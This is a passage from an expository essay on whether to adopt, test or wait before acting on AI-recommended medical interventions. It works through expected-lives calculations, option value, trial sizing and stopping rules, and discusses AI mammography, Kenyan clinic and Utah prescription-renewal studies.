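Defenders of centralized AI advice can reply that Spock's readers kept their old copies, whereas a company can change what its system tells everyone within a day. The company can also log what the system recommended, to whom and when. No one had such records for infant sleep. With them, about 13,000 babies in each sleeping position would have been enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a tripled risk. A system used by millions of parents could reach that number quickly. Each year earlier that the advice changed would have saved about 600 babies in England and Wales.

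The infant sleep case partly supports this reply. Once the authorities changed their advice, front sleeping and SIDS both fell quickly, so widely followed advice can also spread a correction. But the harm took a long time to recognize, and faster software updates would not have shortened that delay.

A central adviser can find harm sooner only if its logs show whether people followed the advice and what happened to them afterward. A chatbot's records of conversations with parents would not include a baby's death two months later unless someone linked those records to death records. The logs must also include enough similar people who did something else for reasons unrelated to their health. Otherwise, the healthy adopter effect would mislead the company as it misled researchers, and having more data would not correct the error.

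Somebody must also look at the results and have the authority to act on them. Investigators had data on infant sleeping position in the 1970s and early 1980s but did not publish them until 1986 or later. A company might also delay, for commercial reasons, so it would help if outsiders could examine the logs.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and found that the dangerous mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk wrong answer. The 15 worst questions accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors, so a company that identified such questions could prevent many errors with a few corrections. Short, accurate explanations from clinicians reduced the models' high-risk errors from 12.0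 to 2.6 percent of answers, but the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology reference site reduced the errors only to 9.6 percent.

A correction must also reach people who have already acted on the old advice and may never ask again. A company can notify its own users if it has kept their contact details, but it can't update copies of a model that others have downloaded, or competitors' models that learned the same mistake from the same sources.

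Finally, the correction has to be right, because a mistaken one spreads just as fast. In 1945 the blanket experiment persuaded people to abandon good advice about infant sleep. A central adviser that responded immediately to every new study would have changed its advice for everyone at once.

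## Deciding whether to adopt, test or wait

Adopting an untested intervention with a 10 percent chance of harm can still save more lives on average than refusing it, if the likely benefit is large enough. Testing it first usually saves even more, as long as people will use the intervention long enough for the benefit of testing to outweigh the harm from the delay. In the example here, that takes between one and six years, depending mostly on how fast the trial is.

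### Lives saved with and without a trial

Suppose an AI system recommends an untested treatment for a condition that a million people develop each year. The treatment has a 46 percent chance of preventing 2 deaths per 1,000 people, a 44 percent chance of doing nothing, and a 10 percent chance of causing 3 deaths per 1,000. The probabilities roughly follow Qureshi's trials of established practices, and the effect sizes are invented.

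If everyone with the condition receives the treatment, the expected result is:

0.46 × 2,000 − 0.10 × 3,000 = 920 − 300 = 620 lives saved a year

Refusing the treatment because it might be harmful would therefore lead to 620 more deaths a year on average. But adopting it carries a one in ten chance of killing 3,000 people a year until somebody notices.

If a trial always gave the right answer, doctors would adopt the treatment only if it worked, saving an average of 920 lives a year (0.46 × 2,000). The extra 300 lives are the value of information, the expected gain from learning more before deciding. All of that gain comes from avoiding the treatment if it is harmful. Learning that the treatment is useless would save no lives, though it would spare people the cost and side effects. No real study can be expected to add more than 300 lives a year, because none can do better than always being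 right.

The price of the trial is what patients lose while it runs. If it takes two years and nobody outside it is treated, testing catches up with immediate adoption after *T* years, where:

920 × (*T* − 2) = 620 × *T*, so *T* = 1,840 ÷ 300 = 6.1 years

This leaves out any lives saved among the trial's own patients. If the trial instead randomizes the whole population, half of it to treatment, it saves an expected 310 lives a year while it runs:

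2 × 310 + 920 × (*T* − 2) = 620 × *T*, so *T* = 1,220 ÷ 300 = 4.1 years

If that trial takes only six months, the break-even point comes much sooner:

0.5 × 310 + 920 × (*T* − 0.5) = 620 × *T*, so *T* = 305 ÷ 300 = 1.0 year

Randomizing more people is one way to get a faster answer. If 3 percent of untreated patients die, a trial needs about 110,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting 2 fewer deaths per 1,000. A trial that enrolled one patient in ten would take more than two years to recruit that many. A trial that enrolled every patient would take less than three months, and could report within six months if the deaths it was meant to prevent occurred soon after treatment.

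Whether a trial is worth the delay also depends on how long people would otherwise go on using the treatment. The reversed cancer practices that Haslam and colleagues listed had been in use for a median of nine years, longer than any of these break-even periods. But if a better treatment will arrive in three years, a two-year trial of the present one will not be worth the delay.

### Changing the chance and size of harm

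The next table keeps the benefit the same and varies the harm. The last three columns show how many years of use it takes for a trial to overtake immediate adoption.

| Chance of harm | Extra deaths per 1,000 if harmful | Lives saved a year if adopted untested | Two-year trial, nobody else treated | Two-year trial, half of everyone treated | Six-month trial, half of everyone treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
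| 3% | 3 | 830 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 6% | 3 | 740 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 820 | 18.4 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3 | 620 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 | 320 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 20 | −1,080 | At once | At once | At once |

When harm is unlikely or mild, the benefits of a slow trial may never make up for the delay, and adopting at once is reasonable. In the last row, adopting the intervention untested is worse than doing nothing. A trial is still worthwhile there, but it should be small, because the expected loss from treating half of everyone for two years is 1,080 lives.

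Adopting an intervention untested is better than refusing it as long as the expected harm is below 920 deaths a year. If the harm would be 3 extra deaths per 1,000, adopting is better up to about a 31 percent chance of harm. If it would be 48 extra deaths per 1,000, as with encainide and flecainide in CAST, the limit is about 2 percent. A user therefore needs some idea of the size of the harm, as well as its chance, to make this decision.

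### Trials that give the wrong answer

Doctors who follow the usual rule for acting on trial results will miss real benefits much more often than they will adopt treatments that don't work. Suppose a trial has 80 percent power and doctors adopt the treatment only if the result is statistically significant. They will miss a real benefit a fifth of the time, so they will save 736 lives a year instead of 920. That is only 116 more than if they adopted the treatment untested, so a two-year trial during which nobody else is treated would take 12.7 years to break even.

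If doctors instead adopted the treatment whenever the trial's estimate was in its favor, whether or not the result was statistically significant, they would miss a real benefit only about 0.3 percent of the time and save about 918 lives a year. They would also adopt about half of the useless treatments, so this rule suits cheap treatments with few side effects.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) objects to the usual rule on general grounds. He points out that researchers normally accept a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20 percent chance of rejecting one that is. The theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason why a doctor who cares about patients should prefer that balance. Manski would judge a rule by its regret, which is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the harm it would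 do. In the example, rejecting a treatment that works leads to 2,000 avoidable deaths a year, and adopting a useless one leads to none.

### How many people to test

The same reasoning can set the size of a test. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a company that tries two versions of something on a few customers and then gives everyone else the version that did better. A larger test picks the better version more often, but it also shows the worse version to more people and leaves fewer to benefit from the answer. If nobody has a reason to expect either version to win, the most profitable number of people to test on each version is:

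*n* = √[(*N* ÷ 4) × *r* + (0.75 × *r*)²] − 0.75 × *r*, where *r* = (*s* ÷ *σ*)²

*N* is the total number of people the decision will affect, *s* is the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and *σ* is how much the true averages of such versions typically vary.

Feit and Berman estimated these figures from 2,101 past website tests. The average click rate was 68 percent, and the true rates of different pages had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, *s* is √(0.68 × 0.32), or 0.466, which makes *r* about 242. If 100,000 people will visit the site, then:

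*n* = √(6,044,000 + 33,000) − 181 = about 2,284 people per version

A conventional test designed to detect a 2 percent relative improvement would need 18,468 per version. The smaller test picks the worse page 10 percent of the time and the larger one 3.6 percent, but the smaller test still produces more total clicks (69,536 against 69,060) because most of its mistakes involve pages that are almost equally good.

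The best test size grows roughly with the square root of the population. For 10 million visitors, the formula gives about 24,400 people per version, which is 11 times as many people but a much smaller share of the total. An AI system with a large audience can therefore learn a great deal by testing on a small fraction of its users. For small groups, a trial may not be worth running. In an example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, when fewer than about 3,000 patients stood to benefit, the best decision was to approve the treatment on prior belief, without a trial.

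The formula isn't suitable as it stands for the million patients. Feit and Berman warn that it makes the test too small when the outcome occurs less than 5 percent of the time, as deaths do in the example. It also assumes that switching versions costs nothing, and it counts only the average result. Someone who wants extra protection against a disaster would need a larger test.

### When adoption is hard to undo

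Doctors could also treat everyone outside a small trial while it runs, and stop if the treatment fails. Over ten years, with a two-year trial, that would save 8,600 lives on average (2 × 620 + 8 × 920), compared with 7,360 for waiting and 6,200 for adopting without a trial. This looks better than waiting because people outside the trial get a treatment that is expected to help while it runs, but it relies on doctors being able to stop using the treatment.

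Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates a model of irreversible decisions from Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now or wait until a second period, when the uncertain future benefits of development will be known. Development is permanent, so only a planner who waits can use that knowledge to choose the better use of the land. The average benefit of choosing with that knowledge is at least as high as the average benefit of the best choice made without it, and the difference is the option value of waiting.

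For the treatment, making the best choice in each possible case would save an average of 920 lives a year, while the single choice with the best average would save 620. The option value is the difference, 300 lives a year, which is also the value of information. Fisher explains that the two match because the option is valuable only if the planner expects to learn something, and the information is valuable only if the planner can still act on it.

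Over ten years, waiting has an option value of 2,400 lives, all from the eight years after the trial. Waiting also forgoes saving 1,240 lives during the trial, so its net advantage over adopting permanently is 1,160 lives. Economists have used "option value" for both the gross and the net figure, and Traeger (2014) explains how the two are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

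The next table shows what happens when part of the harm or cost can't be reversed. In the third column, half of the yearly harm continues after a trial shows that the treatment is dangerous, perhaps because some doctors keep using it. In the fourth, adopting the treatment requires buying equipment with money that can't be recovered and would have saved 3,000 lives if spent on other care.

| Expected lives saved over ten years | Fully reversible | Half of the harm continues | Unrecoverable cost of 3,000 lives |
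|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, never test | 6,200 | 6,200 | 3,200 |
| Adopt, with a two-year trial alongside | 8,600 | 7,400 | 5,600 |
| Randomize everyone for two years, then decide | 7,980 | 7,380 | 5,790 |
| Wait for a two-year trial, then decide | 7,360 | 7,360 | 5,980 |

Adopting early has almost no advantage in the third column, and waiting is better in the fourth because it commits the money only if the treatment works, which happens 46 percent of the time. Waiting becomes the better choice once the cost exceeds about 2,300 lives. It would also have been better than adopting early if everyone had kept using a harmful treatment for more than about four years after the trial showed it was harmful.

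Option value is easy to overstate. OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no trial is planned, we learn nothing by waiting, and 620 lives are lost each year. OECD also notes that waiting can itself do permanent damage, as when the climate warms while governments delay limiting emissions. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Deaths caused by a bad treatment and deaths from withholding a good one are equally permanent, so the option value comes from being able to change the policy.

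### Approving a treatment with research or only in research

Health systems face this choice whenever a drug looks promising but has little evidence behind it. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) adds two options to approval and rejection: "approval with research", which makes the treatment available to everyone while a study runs, and "only in research", which restricts it to people in a suitable study.

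Their checklist has seven questions:

1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
2. Does it involve significant irrecoverable costs?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Can the research be done with approval, or without it?
5. Will other uncertainties, such as future prices or rival treatments, resolve over time?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than what it gives up?

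A treatment is cost-effective in their sense if it produces more health than the same money would produce elsewhere. If research is not worthwhile and there are no large irrecoverable costs, cost-effectiveness alone determines whether to adopt the treatment. If research is worthwhile, the main rules are as follows.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Expected to be cost-effective, and the study can run after approval | Approval with research |
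| Expected to be cost-effective, but approval would prevent the study | Only in research if future patients gain more than current patients lose, otherwise approve |
| Expected to be cost-effective, with large irrecoverable costs | Only in research may be better, even if the study could run after approval |
| Not expected to be cost-effective, and the study can run without approval | Only in research |
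| Not expected to be cost-effective, and only wide use can supply the evidence | Approval with research if the findings are worth more than the loss, otherwise reject |

Approval often prevents the study. Patients who can already get the treatment may refuse to risk being assigned to the comparison group, doctors may think it unethical to ask them, and the manufacturer has little left to gain. In the lives-saved example, the choice is then between adopting permanently and waiting. If the treatment would be used for ten years, waiting saves more lives (7,360 against 6,200), so the treatment should be available only in research. It should be approved if it would be used for only five years, because adoption then saves more lives (3,100 against 2,760). The checklist includes a question about rival treatments because they could shorten the period of use.

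Treatments can have irrecoverable costs, just as buildings and machines do. Claxton and colleagues point out that many treatments have costs to patients or the health system that exceed their benefits at first and are recovered only over years. Someone with a chronic disease can often avoid the risk of an unrecovered loss by waiting for study results, whereas someone with an acute illness can't.

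Claxton, Palmer and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (2011) that restricting a treatment to research can be right even if it is free, when there is enough doubt about whether it works or does harm. This applies directly to AI advice, much of which is free. Approval with research can turn into plain approval if nobody enforces the research requirement. According to the same report, NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, had no credible way to enforce it, since it did not seem ethical to withdraw a treatment just because nobody had done the promised study.

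### Splitting the population between treatments

These calculations all depend on the 46, 44 and 10 percent figures, which a decision-maker may not trust. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, proposes a rule that requires only the best and worst plausible results. He illustrates it with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half.

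For a new treatment and a familiar alternative, Manski chooses the split that minimizes the largest possible regret:

Share who get the new treatment = (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*U* − *L*)

*W* is the known result of the familiar option, and *U* and *L* are the best and worst plausible results of the new one. In the example, no treatment is the baseline, so *W* is 0. *U* is +2 and *L* is −3 lives per 1,000. The share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent.

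| Share treated | Lives lost a year if the treatment is harmful | Lives it fails to save a year if the treatment works | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Other rules give different answers. Maximizing expected lives saved means treating everyone. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, means treating nobody, because it rules out any treatment that might do harm, however unlikely. Splitting avoids both extremes, but if the original probabilities are right, treating 40 percent saves an average of 248 lives a year, compared with 620 for treating everyone.

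The case for splitting is stronger when more patients will need treatment later, because a random split is also an experiment. Manski describes a school district whose students complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the current curriculum. A new program might produce anything from 0 to 4 years, so 32.5 percent of students get it at first. As each year's results narrow the range, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. Under this rule, each group gets the best split that current knowledge allows, so no students have to accept a worse choice for the sake of later ones.

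Some people will object that similar patients deserve the same treatment. Manski replies that a random split gives them the same chances, if not the same outcomes, and that societies already accept this in jury service, tax audits and military drafts. Some policies can't be split because each one also affects people assigned to another. For example, carbon emissions warm the planet for everyone, including people under a stricter rule.

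A more practical problem is that the answer depends heavily on the worst case. If the new treatment might cause 48 extra deaths per 1,000, the share falls from 40 to 4 percent, however unlikely those deaths are. The rule is most useful when people can agree on the range of possible outcomes but not on their probabilities.

### The case for adopting at once

Speed matters most in an emergency, so an emergency is a good reason to reject a slow trial, but not a fast one. Suppose an epidemic will last one year and affect a million people. Adopting the intervention at once saves an expected 620 lives, while a two-year trial ends too late to save anyone. Randomizing everyone for six months and then acting on the result saves an expected 615, almost as many, and also provides evidence for the next epidemic.

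Some effects are so large that a trial would add little. If a disease kills 90 percent of patients, the chance that at least 8 of the first 10 treated would survive with a useless treatment is about one in 2.7 million, provided nobody picked those ten for their better prospects. The benefit of a treatment that prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 can never be this obvious, and most recommended interventions are expected to have effects closer to that size.

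The lack of any alternative also favors adoption, because patients have less to lose. If everyone dies without treatment, the new treatment can't do worse, and under Manski's formula everyone should get it. Desperate cases can still mislead doctors about what works, as happened with inhaled nitric oxide for severe lung failure.

### The case for waiting

Waiting for a trial makes most sense when patients lose little by the delay. A person with mild, stable symptoms can wait a year for an answer with almost no harm, but a person with a fast-moving cancer could die in that time. Waiting also makes sense when harm might appear late, because early adopters could be injured before anyone saw a warning.

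The strongest argument for waiting is that adoption can prevent anyone from discovering that it was a mistake. It shrinks the comparison group and, as with flecainide, makes some doctors unwilling to enroll their patients in a trial. If this goes far enough, an intervention can no longer be adopted and tested at the same time, and a harmful one could stay in use for decades.

The probabilities may also be too favorable, particularly for something an AI system has invented. If the chance of benefit were 30 percent and the chance of harm 20 percent, adopting the treatment untested would have no net benefit on average, because it would save 600 lives a year and lose 600. A reliable trial would still save 600 a year. A trial therefore has a larger advantage over immediate adoption when less is known about the proposal.

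### A decision table

In the next table, "severe" means death or lasting injury. "Easy to stop" means people could and would give up the intervention soon after a bad result.

| Easy to stop? | Worst plausible harm | Good randomized trials of the outcome that matters | Observational studies, surrogates or expert opinion | A plausible mechanism or an AI prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mild | Adopt | Adopt, with a trial alongside | Run a short randomized test, then decide |
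| Yes | Severe | Adopt, and watch for rare harms | Randomize as many people as possible, then decide | Use only in a trial that starts small |
| No | Mild | Adopt | Test before committing the money | Use only in a trial |
| No | Severe | Adopt in stages | Use only in a trial | Use only in a trial, after smaller safety studies |

A new checkout page for an online store belongs in the first row. It is easy to withdraw and can't hurt anyone badly, so a week of testing is enough. The treatment in the lives-saved example belongs in the second row if it rests on expert opinion. Randomizing everyone for six months would save about 8,900 lives over ten years, more than any of the slower options. If the treatment were a permanent implant, it would move to the last row, and doctors should use it only in a trial.

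If no trial is possible, the user has to compare the expected benefit with the expected harm, as in the first calculation, and check whether the answer still holds under less favorable probabilities. In the bottom right corner it usually won't, so refusing is the sensible default unless doing nothing is also likely to be disastrous.

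## Building a randomized trial into adoption

Trial-gated adoption means widening the use of an intervention only as it passes randomized tests, with rules fixed before the first patient enrolls. The rules specify what to compare, which outcomes count, whom or what to randomize, how many people to include, when to stop or widen use, and who decides. A pilot of a few hundred patients can reveal common problems, but it is too small to rule out a rise in deaths that would kill thousands of people if a million followed the same advice.

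### The recommendation and the comparison

Suppose an AI system recommends adding a cheap drug to the usual care of people leaving the hospital after pneumonia. In this invented example, 2 percent of these patients die within 90 days. The trial's written plan, or protocol, should specify the drug, dose, duration and eligible patients precisely enough for another hospital to repeat the treatment. The comparison group should receive usual care.

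This trial tests one intervention, the drug, and its result stays valid however the AI system changes, because the drug stays the same. A trial could instead test the AI system, by comparing patients whose doctors consult it with patients whose doctors don't. That trial would cover all the system's advice at once, but its result would strictly apply only to the version tested, used by similar doctors.

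Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is going through ordinary clinical trials. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the drug's Phase 3 trial began on September 9. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The trial will show whether this drug works, but not whether the AI system's next suggestion will work.

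### Outcomes

The main outcome should be something patients care about, which for the pneumonia drug is death within 90 days, not a blood test result. The protocol should name it before the trial starts, because investigators who compare 20 unrelated outcomes have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the drug does nothing.

Deaths are often too rare for a trial of affordable size, so investigators may combine several bad events into one outcome. This gives them more events to count, but a return visit for a lingering cough then counts as much as a death, so they should also report each kind of event separately. Whoever classifies the events should not know which treatment the patient received.

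### What to randomize

| What to randomize | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients | Drugs and other treatments that one patient can receive without affecting the next | Doctors may carry over what they learn from one patient to another |
| Doctors or clinics | Advice, training and software that change how a doctor works | Needs more patients, because those who share a doctor or clinic tend to have similar outcomes |
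| The order in which clinics start | Rollouts that will reach every clinic anyway | Outcomes may change over time for other reasons, and the comparison ends when the last clinic starts |

Randomizing the order of rollout suits an organization that has already decided to adopt an intervention. If a hospital group can train only five of its 20 hospitals at a time, it can choose the first five by lottery. The hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison group, and none of them waits longer than the training schedule requires.

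New treatments in publicly funded trials have beaten established ones only slightly more than half the time, so a plausible case for a treatment usually leaves real doubt about it. Some doctors will still object that it is unethical to let chance decide who gets a recommended treatment. Cardiologists who kept their patients out of CAST thought the same about flecainide, which the trial found increased deaths. Patients can also refuse to take part. The objection is sound when good trials have already answered the question, and then nobody should run another.

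### How many people it takes to detect harm

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.85 is the multiplier for 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the pneumonia drug raises the death rate from 2 to 2.5 percent:

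*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.005² = about 13,800 people per group

A pilot with 125 people in each group would have less than a 5 percent chance of detecting this rise. On average, two or three people would die with usual care and about three with the drug.

Randomizing doctors or clinics increases the number by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per doctor or clinic − 1) × correlation

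The correlation measures how similar outcomes are among patients who share a doctor or clinic. Even a small correlation matters. At 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5 with 90 patients per doctor and 3.8 with 500 patients per clinic.

| Death rate rises from 2% to | Extra deaths per million people | People per group, randomizing patients | People per group, design effect 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20,000 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
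| 3% | 10,000 | 3,800 | 5,700 |
| 2.5% | 5,000 | 13,800 | 20,700 |
| 2.2% | 2,000 | 80,700 | 121,000 |
| 2.1% | 1,000 | 315,000 | 473,000 |

Detecting a harm half as large takes a trial roughly four times as large. No affordable trial will detect the smallest harms in the table, so the organization has to decide how large a harm the trial must be able to rule out.

### Harms that nobody has seen yet

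Some harms almost never happen without the intervention, such as a distinctive allergic reaction to a new drug. If nobody in a trial has one, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

Upper limit = 3 ÷ number of people who received the intervention

The rule approximates the highest reaction rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no reactions. If each person has a probability *p* of reacting, the chance that none of *n* people react is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

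| People who received it, with no cases | Highest plausible rate | Cases that rate would cause among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 2,400 |
| 4,700 | 1 in 1,570 | 640 |
| 13,800 | 1 in 4,600 | 220 |

The rule works only if somebody would recognize a case of the harm. It doesn't help with deaths after pneumonia, because some patients die anyway and an extra death looks like any other. Detecting such harms requires a comparison group.

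### Rules for stopping and widening

The pneumonia trial could have three gates. The table shows how large an effect each gate can detect and how many people would die before the trial reached it if the drug raised the death rate to 2.5 percent.

| Gate | People given the drug so far | Smallest rise from 2% it would probably detect | Extra deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | To about 7% | 1 |
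| 2 | 3,800 | To 3% | 19 |
| 3 | 13,800 | To 2.5% | 69 |
| Full adoption, no trial | 1,000,000 | – | 5,000 |

A good rule for wider adoption requires the trial's confidence interval to exclude the largest harm the organization would accept, so a small trial with a wide interval fails and has to continue. A common mistake is to require only that the trial found no significant harm, a test any small trial can pass.

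The rules must also account for repeated looks at the data. With three equally spaced looks, each using the 5 percent level, a useless drug has about an 11 percent chance of seeming to make a difference at least once. Requiring a P value below 0.022 at each look lowers that chance to 5 percent.

Gates take time, and if the drug works, people it could have saved die during the delay. As in the earlier lives-saved example, enrolling more patients shortens the delay but exposes more people to the drug before anyone knows whether it is safe.

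The protocol should name who may stop the trial and who may expand use of the intervention. An independent safety board should see the results as they come in, as one did in CAST. Neither the company that sells the AI system nor a manager who has publicly backed the recommendation should have the final say.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

The largest completed trial here tested an AI system that helps read mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

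The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years after the last one. This is a better choice than the number of cancers found, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble. The trial tested for non-inferiority rather than superiority, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than with standard reading.

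| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed narrowly. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, which would be about 3 extra per 10,000 women. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

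The investigators reported the results in stages. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes an interim analysis in 2023 that found 44 percent less screen-reading work for radiologists, and a later one that found 29 percent more cancers detected. A health service that adopted the system in 2023 would have known that it saved labor, but not whether it missed more of the dangerous cancers.

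The trial is complete, and Gommers and colleagues say that health services may consider using the system. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, the investigator Kristina Lång calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness. Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, and showing this would take a much larger or longer trial.

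### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The Swedish system does one narrow task, whereas a tool called AI Consult comments on almost anything a primary care clinician might do. It runs inside the electronic medical records of Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. As the clinician types, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem.

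*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported early results of 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But the study measured errors in the notes, which are a surrogate for what happens to patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. If it had randomized patients instead, officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients in the control group. The records system turned the tool on for 52 officers' logins and off for the other 51. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to take part, and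 enrollment took 12 weeks in 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned escalation to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and physicians classified the events without knowing which officers had the tool.

The team planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent. The formula above gives about 2,300 patients per group. Multiplying by a design effect of 1.5 and allowing for 10 percent dropout gives about 7,700 in total, and the team aimed for 9,000. The trial was sized to detect a halving of treatment failures, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool, so it had little chance of detecting a more modest benefit.

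| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjusted result favors the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. One likely reason is that the split between the groups varied by clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading. Balancing the groups within each clinic would have made the result depend less on adjustment.

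Experts rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Patient outcomes didn't clearly improve, perhaps because many patients recover whatever the officer does, or because officers often set the advice aside. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent.

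A single success can give a different impression. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The child may well have benefited, but any patients harmed because of the tool would be harder to notice, and the trial counted both kinds of outcome.

Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Even if they would have recognized every case, by the rule of three the tool could still seriously injure up to about 1 patient in 1,560. The data are also consistent with the tool nearly doubling the odds of death or hospitalization from any cause. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in that outcome would require about 60,000 patients per group by the formula, before allowing for clustering. Analysts who advised the team also concluded that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients,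 and the team decided not to extend it.

The trial's safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a pause, but the protocol had no preset rule for stopping early if the tool showed a benefit. The trial is complete, and its results appeared in summer 2026. The tool costs about 4 cents per patient and is easy to switch off, so a clinic could reasonably keep it because it improves the notes, and continue to watch for harm. The clinic would not yet have good grounds to tell patients that the tool makes them healthier.

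### Utah's staged permission

Utah has gates but no randomization. A state program can suspend particular rules for a company while it tries out an AI product. In the first medical pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

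1. A doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterward.
3. Doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. Its original list of 192 drugs included flecainide, one of the drugs that raised death rates in CAST. If a patient had a heart attack after the original prescription and the system did not detect it, a routine renewal could repeat the mistake that CAST exposed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that flecainide is no longer on the list. The office also made the first phase stricter by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance.

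The state has published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In 97 percent of cases, the first doctor or a second one considered the renewal appropriate. The doctors judged 31 percent of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious.

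Whether the system passes could depend on how the state counts agreement. The state's newer pilots, in which AI starts treatments, require at least 95 percent agreement. By that standard, Doctronic's system would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass if a second doctor could overrule the first.

Agreement is also a limited measure of safety, because it misses any mistake that the doctors share. Rare errors are hard to find too. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, a sample of 250 renewals would have a 78 percent chance of containing no such errors, and a sample of 1,250 would have a 29 percent chance.

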